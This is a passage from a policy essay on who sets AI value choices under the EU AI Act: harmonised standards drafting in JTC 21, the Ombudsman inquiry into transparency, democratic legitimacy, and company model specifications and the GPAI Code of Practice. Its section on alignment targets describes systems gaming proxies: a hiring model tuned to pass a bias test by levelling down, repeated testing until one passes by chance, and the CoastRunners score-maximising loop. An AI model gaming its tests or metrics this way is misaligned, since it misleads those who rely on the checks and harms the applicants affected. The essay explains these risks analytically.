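The Commission argues that draft standards have no legal effect until they are cited. It says the court ruling that gave the public access to cited standards does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, and that the Commission must refuse requests for these documents in order to protect commercial interests.

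EU law requires more openness about legislation. In *Council v Access Info Europe* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a ruling that the Council could not withhold the names of governments that had proposed changes to a draft law. The Court relied on EU rules that require particular openness for legislative documents. A standard is not legislation in that sense, so the case is only an analogy, but it shows that negotiators can work without complete anonymity.

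### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory challenged these reasons through the EU's complaints system. On 12 May 2025 it asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational aspects, which writes the risk and quality management standards. On 16 July, before it had received an answer, it complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, open up the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests.

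The Commission answered the request for documents on 28 August. It said the department responsible did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held nothing showing the experts' affiliations. Corporate Europe Observatory could have asked for a formal review but did not. The Commission later told the Ombudsman that five officials from the AI Office and a few colleagues could log in to JTC 21's folders. EU access rules apply to documents an institution holds, and much may depend on whether access to a file on another organisation's platform counts as holding it.

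Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. She wrote in the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the standards bodies would have to address "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about how to design and use high-risk AI. In thirteen questions, she asked how the Commission monitors and reviews the standards, which confidentiality rules apply, and whom the experts represent. She also asked to inspect the interim reviews and a list of members with their affiliations.

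The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with the *James Elliott* ruling, in which the Court relied on the Commission's monitoring of the process.

The Commission took a different tone in its reply of 12 February 2026, acknowledging that it had a central role before, during and after drafting and saying that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC must also report every six months on how they have helped different interests to take part. But the Commission maintained that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text and procedure comply with EU law. On that view, if experts choose between two lawful caps on wrongful rejections, the Commission can ask who took part in the decision but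 cannot tell them which cap to choose.

On 30 April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote that important issues about openness remained after the reply, and that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require disclosure of agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for such documents.

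The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. The European Ombudsman concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho nevertheless stressed that transparency is important when designing measures that will play a key part in applying EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so.

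These suggestions do not bind the Commission. The Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private associations, so the finding concerns only how the Commission supervised them. It does not establish that the drafting is open enough or that a court would refuse access to the minutes.

The Commission could use its next standardisation request to require CEN and CENELEC to provide figures on who employs their experts and to publish summaries of unresolved objections, alongside the existing six-monthly reports. The two bodies could refuse, but the Commission might then write common specifications instead.

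A lasting change would probably need legislation, such as the proposed successor to Regulation 1025/2012. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the proposal's aims as faster standards and more representation for smaller companies. While negotiating the text, Parliament and the Council could add a duty to publish experts' affiliations and meeting minutes. Without that duty, faster drafting would leave outsiders even less time to learn what the experts are debating.

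## Democratic legitimacy

Even if a standards committee published its minutes and paid for every interest group to attend, it could still lack the authority to decide how many wrongful rejections are tolerable. Critics of the AI Act argue that such decisions belong to the public and its representatives. Defenders answer that elected representatives chose this system and can change it. The dispute is partly about what makes a rule legitimate.

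### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists call a rule legitimate if people have good reason to accept it even when they dislike the result. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) describes legitimating arguments as those that create a moral duty to obey collective decisions that go against one's preferences.

Scharpf distinguishes two sources of democratic legitimacy. A rule has input legitimacy if it expresses the preferences of the people it governs, usually through elections. It has output legitimacy if it serves the common interest by solving problems that people cannot solve alone, without sacrificing individuals or minorities. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2010) added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the decision-makers work efficiently, answer for their decisions, let citizens see the relevant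 information and listen to organised interests.

A standard might cap wrongful rejections by a hiring tool. The cap's input legitimacy depends on whether anyone answerable to voters chose it. Its throughput legitimacy depends on whether a trade union could read the draft, comment on it and get an answer. Its output legitimacy depends on whether it reduces wrongful rejections without shifting them onto a minority. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) applies these three concepts to AI standards and concludes that standards processes often lack input legitimacy and may also lack the other two.

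Legitimacy is different from legality and effectiveness. A rule is legal if its makers had the power to make it and followed the correct procedure. It is effective if it achieves its aim, whether or not the aim is a good one. A standard that gets every provider to keep perfect records is effective at record-keeping, even if the records describe limits that nobody outside the companies would accept.

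Illegitimate rules can also be effective because people fear the penalty for breaking them. Scharpf (2007), in *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy*, notes that a government relying on fear alone has to spend heavily on controls and sanctions. Scharpf also distinguishes whether people accept a rule from whether they ought to. Few job applicants know that AI standards exist, so their silence doesn't show that they accept them. The critics are arguing about what people ought to accept.

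Elections alone do not make a choice legitimate. If all 100,000 applicants in the earlier example voted only in their own interest, the hiring tool that burdens the minority would win by 95,000 votes to 5,000, because it makes fewer mistakes about everyone else. Scharpf argues that "the will of the people" justifies majority rule only if the majority cares about the minority's welfare. Since nobody can rely on the majority to do so, democracies add constitutional rights and independent courts.

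### The argument in four premises

As early as 2021, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* described standardisation as arguably the place where the real rule-making would occur. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that private rules that form part of EU law arouse mistrust because no democratic debate precedes their adoption and the Official Journal does not print them in full. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, warns that the AI Act's reliance on standards and conformity assessment may leave too much to private governance.

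Their shared argument has four premises:

1. AI standards settle value choices.
2. These choices bind the public or seriously affect it.
3. Choices of this kind need authorisation by the public and accountability to it.
4. The standards process does not provide enough of either.

If all four are true, the standards lack democratic legitimacy. The word "enough" makes the conclusion a matter of degree.

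### Do the standards settle value choices?

A standards body could deny the first premise by saying that it only writes down what society already agrees on. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) call this consensus tracking. They studied the history of one major standards body and found that it had usually done this. If everyone agrees that a hiring tool must not reject people for their religion, a committee that writes this into a standard has not made a choice of its own.

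This defence works only where people agree. They do not agree, for example, on whether to cap wrongful rejections overall or for each group, so a committee has no consensus to record. Committees can also mistake agreement among their own members for agreement in society, as may have happened with the organisational concept of risk in SC 42. Laux and colleagues warn that consensus tracking creates a false sense of safety because it is fallible.

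When drafters cannot agree, they tend to leave the choice to the provider, as in prEN 18228. That is also a value choice, so the first premise still holds. But adding consumer groups to the committee would not give them a say over a limit that a company sets later.

### Whom do they affect?

An applicant cannot opt out of the limit a vendor has chosen, even though a cited standard is formally voluntary and the vendor can use another method.

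A more serious objection is that people have no right to a say in standards merely because standards affect them. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 that if four men propose to a woman, her decision affects all of them, yet none of them has a right to vote on it. Companies also make many decisions that change applicants' lives, such as closing a branch, without asking the public.

The state backs a cited standard, and the presumption of conformity binds even the authority that is supposed to protect the applicant, whereas no official has to defer to a standard that a company follows voluntarily. The second premise is therefore much stronger for EN 18286 than for ISO/IEC 42001, unless a law or a dominant buyer has made ISO/IEC 42001 hard to avoid.

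Some European institutions have resisted the idea that standards are law. According to the European Law Blog (2017), the European Parliament adopted a resolution on standards that year without mentioning *James Elliott*, and CEN and CENELEC welcomed the resolution as confirming their view that standards are not part of EU law. *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* (2024) reads *James Elliott* narrowly, as concerning only the Court's power to answer questions from national courts. This reading is hard to reconcile with *Public.Resource.Org*, which did not come from a national court. The judges in that case still relied on the standards being part of EU law when they ordered access to them.

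Arguing that standards are not law would not answer the critics, because the EU courts would then have less reason to review standards. That would weaken one of the main safeguards that defenders of the system cite.

### Must the public authorise such choices?

Democracies leave many important decisions to unelected people. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni, in *On Democracy and “Public Interest” in the EU*, cite Scharpf's examples of justified delegation: constitutional courts, central banks, criminal prosecution and technical administration. A central bank that raises interest rates can put far more people out of work than a faulty hiring tool can. If the third premise required a vote on every value choice, it would rule out independent central banks too.

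The critics therefore need a weaker premise, one that allows delegation under suitable conditions. Giandomenico Majone, a theorist of EU regulation, proposed one such condition. He argued that independent experts may decide questions of efficiency, where a good answer can benefit people generally, but that decisions that redistribute benefits and burdens must be made through majority politics. Under this condition, experts could choose a log format or a way to test for automation bias, but not which of the two caps to use, because either cap spares some applicants at the expense of others.

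Majone's distinction is imprecise, since even a log format costs some firms more to adopt than others. It is useful for identifying the clauses that most need public authorisation, not for sorting whole standards into two categories.

Expert agencies also have duties that standards bodies do not. EU legislation created the European Medicines Agency and defines its tasks. The agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests, whereas a consultant in JTC 21 does not have to tell the public who pays them. The agency also gives reasons for its opinions. The Commission takes the final decision on most of the medicines the agency assesses, and the applicant company can challenge that decision in court.

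Orwat and colleagues assume that protecting fundamental rights is primarily the state's duty. On that view, a legislature may ask private experts for help but remains responsible for what they decide. Agencies do not always meet this condition either. Volpato's *Controlling the Invisible* (2019) discusses the accountability of EU agencies and standards bodies together, because both help implement EU law although the treaty article on implementation mentions neither.

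### Does the process provide enough?

The European Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council approved it in May. The text included the presumption of conformity, so elected representatives knowingly gave standards their legal effect. The legislature had already amended Regulation 1025/2012 in 2022 so that only national standards bodies take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests. The change mattered most for ETSI, where companies vote directly. The Commission later left ETSI out of its request for AI standards, which *The European Telecommunication Standards Institute (ETSI)* interprets as a signal that standards bodies need inclusive procedures.

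This is real authorisation, but it covers the procedure more than the choices made through it. Members of Parliament who voted for "acceptable" risk could not know whether that would mean a 1% cap overall, a 2% cap for each group or whatever cap a vendor prefers. They can correct the outcome later by amending the Act, but only the Commission can formally propose an amendment, and Parliament would first have to notice a problem in a document that few of its members will read.

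The Commission's power to refuse citation adds some accountability, since Parliament can dismiss the Commission as a body. But because the Commission leaves the choice between lawful options to the drafters, it answers only for whether the standard is lawful. According to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, ANEC has called for a permanent multidisciplinary team within the Commission to replace the outside consultants who now assess drafts. A team that included specialists in discrimination law might find more breaches of rights, but unless its mandate changed, it would still have to accept a lawful cap that it thought unfair.

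Courts can also intervene, but scholars disagree about how much. Klinger and Senden (2017), in *How Failing Aggregates Brought About a Landmark Decision of the CJEU*, describe *James Elliott* as the first case in which the Court had to decide the normative value of harmonised standards. The legal scholar Harm Schepel had argued that such standards could come before the EU courts more often, through actions to annul the Commission's decisions about them. Cuccuru, in *European Judiciary and Harmonised Standards*, accepts that later developments support Schepel's finding but sees very little room for meaningful oversight.

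One obstacle is the limit on who can sue. Under *Plaumann* (1963), a private person who challenges an EU act addressed to someone else must normally show that it affects them individually, because of circumstances that set them apart from everyone else. The Lisbon Treaty relaxed this rule for some acts but still requires a direct effect on the claimant. A person whom a hiring tool might reject next year could hardly show either kind of effect.

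After being rejected, that person could sue in a national court and ask it to refer the validity of the citation to the Court of Justice. The judges would give the Commission wide discretion on complex technical questions. They could annul the citation of a standard that permitted unlawful discrimination, but they would have no reason to replace one lawful cap with another.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that nobody supervises the standards, because Parliament, the Commission and the courts all have some control. But Parliament's formal objection, the Commission's review and a court case all concern whether the standard breaks the law, so a choice between lawful caps can pass all three without any public body having to defend it.

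### Private procedures as a source of legitimacy

A different defence relies less on parliaments. In *The Constitution of Private Governance* (2005), Schepel examined product standards in Europe, the United States and international trade, and found that standards bodies had developed procedures much like those of public law, with open participation, public comment, consensus and appeals. If these procedures work well, they can give a standard authority, and not all of it has to come from a legislature.

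Formally equal procedures can favour whoever is better organised at home. For *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed companies about rule-making in ISO, IEC and the body that sets international accounting standards. They found that influence required technical expertise and money, but also early knowledge of proposals and a united position. In product standards, European companies had an advantage because each country works through one national body, while the American system is split among hundreds of organisations. The study covers competition between companies and countries and does not measure how job applicants fare, but applicants have neither early information nor a united position.

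Consensus does not fully answer this worry, even though it means that nobody's sustained objection should go unheard. Scharpf considers consensus strongly legitimate on the input side, following a Roman legal maxim that someone who has consented to something cannot claim to be wronged by it. But the maxim protects a rule only against complaints from people who consented, and the applicants never agreed to the wording that the vendors' experts accepted in a working group. Scharpf also points out that the search for consensus can block any effective solution. A clause that asks for an "appropriate" limit because no figure could win general agreement is a fair example.

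Good procedures give a body what Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, calls throughput legitimacy, which is indispensable but no substitute for input or output legitimacy. A well-run committee is more likely to learn what a cap would do to small groups, but it still needs a mandate from someone else to choose the cap.

### EU limits on delegation

Whether the legislature may hand value choices to a private body is a legal question, but court decisions on it reflect similar concerns about responsibility.

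In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two bodies governed by Belgian private law run a scheme that charged steelmakers for the scrap metal they used. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment and won. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and had to be able to review their use strictly against objective criteria. It could not delegate wide discretion, because that would replace its choices with the other body's and so transfer responsibility for them.

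The Court has since been more permissive towards public agencies. In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), it upheld the power of the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope that their price will fall). The Court found that the power was precisely defined and open to judicial review, and noted that the EU legislature had created the agency, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private.

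Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may authorise the Commission to supplement or amend its non-essential elements, but the legislature must decide the essential elements itself. The law may allow Parliament or the Council to revoke the power or block a particular measure. The Court explained a similar limit in a 2012 case about patrols at the EU's sea borders. Without using the legislative procedure, the Council had adopted rules on when border guards could stop ships and detain people. The Court annulled the rules because such powers involve political choices and can interfere seriously with fundamental rights.

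Neither limit clearly covers CEN and CENELEC. Article 290 mentions only the Commission, so it gives standards bodies no power and does not directly restrict them. Defenders add that the legislature has transferred no power, because CEN could publish AI standards without the AI Act, nobody has to follow those standards, and their legal effect comes from the Commission's decision to cite them.

Critics argue that if even the Commission may not decide essential matters, a private association certainly may not. They also say the system does not meet the *Meroni* conditions for delegating power. According to *Delegation of Rulemaking Power to European Standards Organizations*, they object particularly to the lack of administrative and judicial control over the standards bodies.

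The Court has not settled this. *James Elliott* offers support to both sides, since the Court relied on both the legal effects of cited standards and the Commission's control over the work. The answer should depend largely on how the Commission uses its review. The arrangement looks like permissible help from outside experts if the Commission examines the choices in a standard and takes responsibility for them, but more like the one the Court rejected in 1958 if it cites the standard and treats those choices as outside its responsibility.

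The doctrine is meant to keep political choices with public institutions, but it could move them further away unless a public institution makes the choice itself. If JTC 21 wrote a 2% cap for each group into prEN 18228, a vendor could object that a private committee had made a political choice. The committee would run less legal risk by leaving the limit open, but the vendor would then make the choice, and it has even less of a public mandate than the committee.

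### The three pathways

Laux and colleagues write that standards bodies could answer hard normative questions, pass them on, or require providers to disclose how they have answered them.

If a committee settled a value question by writing a cap into the standard, vendors would know what to aim for and inspectors could check the result. But standardisation discussions are technical and tend to exclude non-experts and the public, so the committee lacks a mandate for such a choice, and the clearer its answer, the more it would need one.

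A committee that only writes down the existing consensus avoids claiming an authority it does not have, but it leaves AI developers or users to define what fairness requires. Laux and colleagues think the Commission has in effect postponed the ethical problem by designing the Act this way.

They prefer "ethical disclosure by default", in which standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting. People with the legitimacy to make a decision in its local context would then have the information they need, and providers would have less room to decide alone. This addresses the fourth premise by moving decisions towards people who can answer for them.

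In German workplaces with a works council, which employees elect, the employer needs the council's consent to its guidelines for selecting staff. Since 2021 this rule has expressly covered guidelines drawn up with the help of AI. A works council that saw a tool's error rates for each group could reject its selection criteria. But the council represents current employees, and the rejected applicants did not elect it. Hospitals and welfare offices have the same problem to varying degrees, because the local body that decides may not represent the people the errors affect.

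Disclosure also fails if companies can decide that it does not apply to them. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit, though it sets no pass mark. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. Employers have wide discretion to judge whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report does not prove a violation. Vendors of hiring tools have less discretion under the AI Act, because Annex III lists hiring as a high-risk use. Even so, under a reporting standard, someone would still have to check that the reports are published.

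### Which remedy fixes what

Reformers have proposed several other changes. Each addresses a different part of the argument and leaves somebody different in charge of the cap.

| Remedy | Premise it addresses | Who would choose the cap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body decides | None; it makes the first more clearly true | Committee | A private body makes a political choice |
| Standards body passes the choice on | The first, but only in appearance | Provider | The people affected have no say |
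| Disclosure by default | Fourth | Provider, under pressure from local stakeholders | Needs enforcement and capable local bodies |
| Common specifications | Fourth | Commission and member states | Less industry knowledge, risk of two sets of rules |
| Funded participation | Fourth, mainly throughput | Committee or provider, with more voices heard | Money, and a choice of whom to fund |
| Citizens' panel | Fourth, mainly input | Whoever receives the panel's advice | Time, and weak protection for small groups |
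| Threshold set by legislators | First | Parliament and Council | Slow and hard to adapt |

With common specifications, the Commission makes the choice and member states vote on the text. The public can then hold someone responsible, but the drafting is not necessarily more open than a standards committee's. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, recommends clearer safeguards for transparency, inclusiveness and legitimacy in preparing them. It also recommends using them only in exceptional cases and warns that wider use before the standards system is reformed could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The AI Act lets a member state formally complain that a common specification is inadequate, but gives Parliament no equivalent right. A European Parliament text on other product laws would let Parliament send the Commission a detailed objection,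 which the Commission would have to assess.

Funding societal groups to take part in standard-setting improves the process, but the funder has to decide who represents the public. Consumers and workers have European organisations to represent them, but rejected job applicants, whose interests can differ from those of people in work, have none. Groups that attend meetings may also have little influence. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisations ANEC and BEUC, demands that societal groups be able to shape standards as well as attend meetings. Giving these groups votes would meet that demand, but they are unelected, as are the existing voting members.

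The Commission's proposed successor to Regulation 1025/2012 responds partly to what Adach describes as uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards. Besides its rules on inclusiveness, it would give the public free access to standards developed under EU law (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The law professor Olia Kanevskaia told Euronews (2024) that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling was likely to affect how CEN and CENELEC fund themselves. If free access led them to replace sales of standards with higher membership fees, companies could gain influence.

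The proposal might also undermine its own aims. It is meant to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. It would also allow other standards organisations to contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, but these organisations may have no national committees through which a consumer group could influence the vote. ANEC has warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

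**Citizens' panels** would ask randomly chosen people to study a value choice and recommend an answer. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on what treatments to fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public in 2002. They heard evidence and discussed questions such as whether a patient's age or the severity of an illness should affect funding, while the institute's experts continued to assess the treatments. A panel on hiring tools could likewise recommend an overall cap or a cap for each group and leave the test methods to engineers. The Ada Lovelace Institute did not expect either the AI Act or its standards to answer such political questions, and urged policymakers to explore new institutions.

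A panel's answer depends partly on chance. If 55% of the public favour one cap, a random panel of 100 people will have a majority against it about 13% of the time, even before discussion changes anyone's mind. A minority of 5% of the population would have about five members on the panel, too few to outvote a majority that preferred the overall cap. Organisers can recruit extra members from the minority, but they would have to justify how many. Whoever writes the question also influences the result, since people may answer differently if they hear about 965 rejected applicants than if they hear about a 6% error rate for one group.

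**Thresholds set by legislators** are the only remedy in the table that takes the value choice out of the standard. If the Act itself capped wrongful rejections at 2% of any group, JTC 21 would only have to specify how to count them. But legislation is slow. Before the New Approach, a directive on lawnmower noise took about six years to pass. No single figure would suit both a hiring tool and a cancer detector, so Parliament and the Council would need to agree on many figures and keep them up to date. Elected legislators can also neglect a small minority as easily as a panel can, so discrimination law would still have to limit what they choose.

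As a compromise under Article 290, the legislature could decide that high-risk hiring tools must meet a limit for each group and authorise the Commission to set the figure, which Parliament or the Council could block. The AI Act as adopted gives the Commission no such power over Article 9, so this would require an amendment.

A quicker option is to put the choice into the standardisation request. ANEC wants clearer requests because it believes standards should follow political decisions. For the next version of prEN 18228, the Commission could instruct JTC 21 to require a limit for each group, even if the provider still chose the number. Governments would then have to accept or reject that choice before the experts began writing. However, the European Parliament has no vote at that stage, and a standards body can refuse the request.

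## Standards as alignment targets

If JTC 21 wrote a cap on wrongful rejections into a standard, it would also tell developers how a hiring tool should behave. AI researchers would call the cap part of the tool's alignment target, the set of values, rules or preferences that an AI system is meant to act on. A melanoma detector's target might be to find most melanomas without raising too many false alarms. A chatbot's target covers much more, including which requests to refuse and whose instructions to follow.

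### Choosing a target and meeting it

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into two problems. The technical problem is making a system reliably act on a target, and the normative problem is choosing the target. An engineer whose tool never exceeds a given cap has solved the technical problem for that cap, but has not shown that the cap is fair. An employer and a works council could also agree on a fair cap and then buy a tool that exceeds it.

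Gabriel doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem once and let others add the values later, because the way developers build a system may limit which values they can give it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This suits goals that can be measured as a total, such as the number of correct decisions. A right is harder to express as a reward, or as a numerical cap, because it protects each person whatever the total.

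Developers can also let a system infer its target from examples of human behaviour. But as Gabriel points out, someone still has to decide whose behaviour it should learn from. Developers who train a hiring tool on a company's past decisions in effect treat the managers who made those decisions as moral experts. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that researchers have concentrated on the technical problem, and warns that separating it from the normative problem hides how the two interact.

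Alignment also depends on whose aims the target represents. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) defines alignment using the principal-agent framework from economics, in which one party relies on another to act on its behalf. A hiring tool, for example, acts for the employer, so it can follow the employer's instructions perfectly and still treat applicants badly. The instructions may also fail to match what the employer wants. An employer who wants reliable staff may tell the tool to prefer people without career gaps, and would then lose many reliable people who took time off to care for a child.

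### From a clause to a model's behaviour

A standard can change a model only through what developers do in response. If a clause requires a certain test result, developers can train the model to improve on that metric, or they can make the result a condition of release and discard versions that fail. Either way, the metric becomes part of the target, even if the drafters meant it only as a check. ISO/IEC TS 12791 requires a bias test but lets the company choose the metric, so the standard makes it likely that some fairness metric will influence the model but doesn't determine which one.

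Definitions affect what developers measure. Under the European drafts' narrow definition of harm, for example, a developer has no reason to test for environmental damage that threatens nobody's health or rights. Without those tests, the developer would not train a system to avoid such damage or withhold its release because of it.

A process standard lets the provider set the target. Under prEN 18228, a provider's management must document its criteria for acceptable risk. A manager who has to sign a document that allows the system to wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants may decide on 5% instead. The documentation requirement can therefore change the target, but the standard's drafters cannot predict by how much or in which direction. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the standards for high-risk systems give providers considerable discretion over how they comply.

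### A hiring model tuned to pass a bias test

Suppose a standard did set a limit, under which the share of qualified applicants that a hiring tool shortlists may differ by at most five percentage points between groups. Group A has 500 qualified applicants and group B has 200. The vendor's current model exceeds the limit, partly because its training data included few of the foreign diplomas common in group B. The vendor could release either of two new versions.

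| Version | Qualified applicants shortlisted, group A | Qualified applicants shortlisted, group B | Gap | Qualified applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 400 (80%) | 120 (60%) | 20 points | 180 |
| Retrained on more diplomas | 400 (80%) | 152 (76%) | 4 points | 148 |
| Stricter with group A | 325 (65%) | 120 (60%) | 5 points | 255 |

Both new versions pass. If the drafters wanted to stop people losing interviews because of where they studied, only the retrained version does that. The stricter version shortlists nobody new from group B and rejects another 75 qualified people from group A. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell criticised this effect in 2023, calling it levelling down.

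A vendor that openly set a higher bar for group A would probably be committing direct discrimination. But the training process can produce much the same result without anyone intending it. Suppose it minimises

E + λ × G,

where E is the share of qualified applicants rejected, G is the gap between the groups, and λ is the weight the vendor gives to the gap. Moving from the current model to the stricter one raises E from 180/700 to 255/700, an increase of about 0.107, and lowers G by 0.15. The stricter model therefore scores better whenever

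0.15 × λ > 0.107, or λ > 0.71.

The retrained version would score even better at any weight, because it lowers both E and G. But training can produce it only if the data include enough foreign diplomas. If a vendor lacks such data and keeps raising λ until the model passes, it may end up with the stricter version.

Using the test only as a release criterion causes a different problem. Suppose an unfair model has a one in ten chance of passing because the test sample is small. If the vendor builds 20 such models and tests each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The vendor may then sincerely believe it has fixed the bias.

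Gabriel explains that developers can rarely specify everything they care about, so a system usually optimises a proxy, and the best result on the proxy can be bad by the developers' real standards. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system trained to maximise its score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Companies can also exploit a proxy deliberately. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

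The drafters could add a rule that no group's shortlisting rate may fall, and have an outside body keep the test data secret. These changes would catch the stricter version and make a pass by luck less likely. But the rule would be a value choice too, because it would block a tool that helped group B greatly but slightly lowered group A's rate.

### What developers write for their own models

Companies that develop general-purpose models write much more detailed targets than any standards committee has. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a target for training and evaluation. The Spec includes hard rules that neither users nor the businesses building on a model can override, and defaults that they can change. For example, a model should help a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and it violates the Spec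 if it first makes the user address the ethics of selling tobacco. Many people would disagree with that choice, and no measurement could resolve the disagreement.

Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company has also consulted outsiders. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked sets of four possible answers to sensitive prompts. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying the Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. All participants had to read English, and OpenAI selected the prompts.

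Few members of the public take part in a standards enquiry, but national bodies can vote a draft down, as they did with the first version of EN 18286. OpenAI's participants were a broader group than a typical standards committee, but they could not block anything.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's equivalent document, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models. It plays "a crucial role" in training them, and its listed authors include several Claude models. Willison (2026) notes that the company acknowledged fifteen outside reviewers and effectively released the document into the public domain. Anyone can therefore copy the text and publish criticisms alongside it, unlike with a standard.

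An earlier version told the model to prefer responses that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", without further explanation. The words come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments adopted in 1948. A company can borrow a target from a public text, but it still chooses the passages and decides what they mean in practice. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, points out that this version had no principles on how independently the model may act, which matters for keeping it under human control.

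Publishing an alignment target does not show how much a company used it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic's technical report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not mention its constitution-based training method and emphasised human and AI feedback instead.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, falls between a company's own document and a standard. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office drafted it. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting, and participants commented in writing on successive drafts. Model providers also had workshops with the lead drafters, while other groups were mostly limited to large plenary meetings at which few could speak. The drafters did not need consensus, so they could keep a clause that many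 participants opposed, but in practice they needed a text that companies would sign and the Commission would accept.

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to the most advanced models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. A signatory has to define its own criteria for acceptable risk, as under prEN 18228, but the Code specifies more about their form. For the main risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The signatory must also allow a safety margin, and may proceed with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

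The Code deals with alignment targets in Measure 7.1. Before releasing a model, the company must give the AI Office a specification of how it intends the model to operate. The specification must cover the model's principles, how the model should prioritise those principles and the instructions it receives, and the topics on which it should refuse instructions. The company must also include the system prompt, the text that a model receives before a conversation starts.

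The measure does not specify which principles companies should adopt or how detailed the principles should be. In Chan's view, the principles must include every detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. For example, a ban on helping people obtain chemical weapons should make clear whether the model may still explain general facts about them. By the same reasoning, a company would not have to explain whether its model should help plan a tobacco business.

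| Document | Who wrote it | Who could object | Public? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standard | Experts in JTC 21 | Anyone, through a national body; national bodies vote | For a fee, or on request to the Commission | Presumption of conformity |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI staff | Staff; outsiders can send feedback | Free | OpenAI's own decision |
| Claude's Constitution | Anthropic staff and Claude models | Staff and invited reviewers | Free to read and copy | Anthropic's own decision |
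| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Nine independent experts | Registered participants; the Commission and member states could withhold endorsement | Free | Helps signatories to show compliance, but is not conclusive |

The companies' documents have the least legal force but influence training most directly. The Code also gives them some regulatory weight, because an official who has a company's specification can compare it with the model's behavior.

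In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign in 2025. According to Chan, the Commission expects providers that have not signed to explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code, so the Code affects them as well. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

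### Standards for general-purpose models

The Commission could also request harmonised standards for general-purpose models, since Article 40 of the AI Act provides for requests covering the obligations in Chapter V (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). As of October 2026 it had not done so. Providers of these models therefore cannot yet rely on a presumption of conformity, which, according to the European Commission, only harmonised standards confer.

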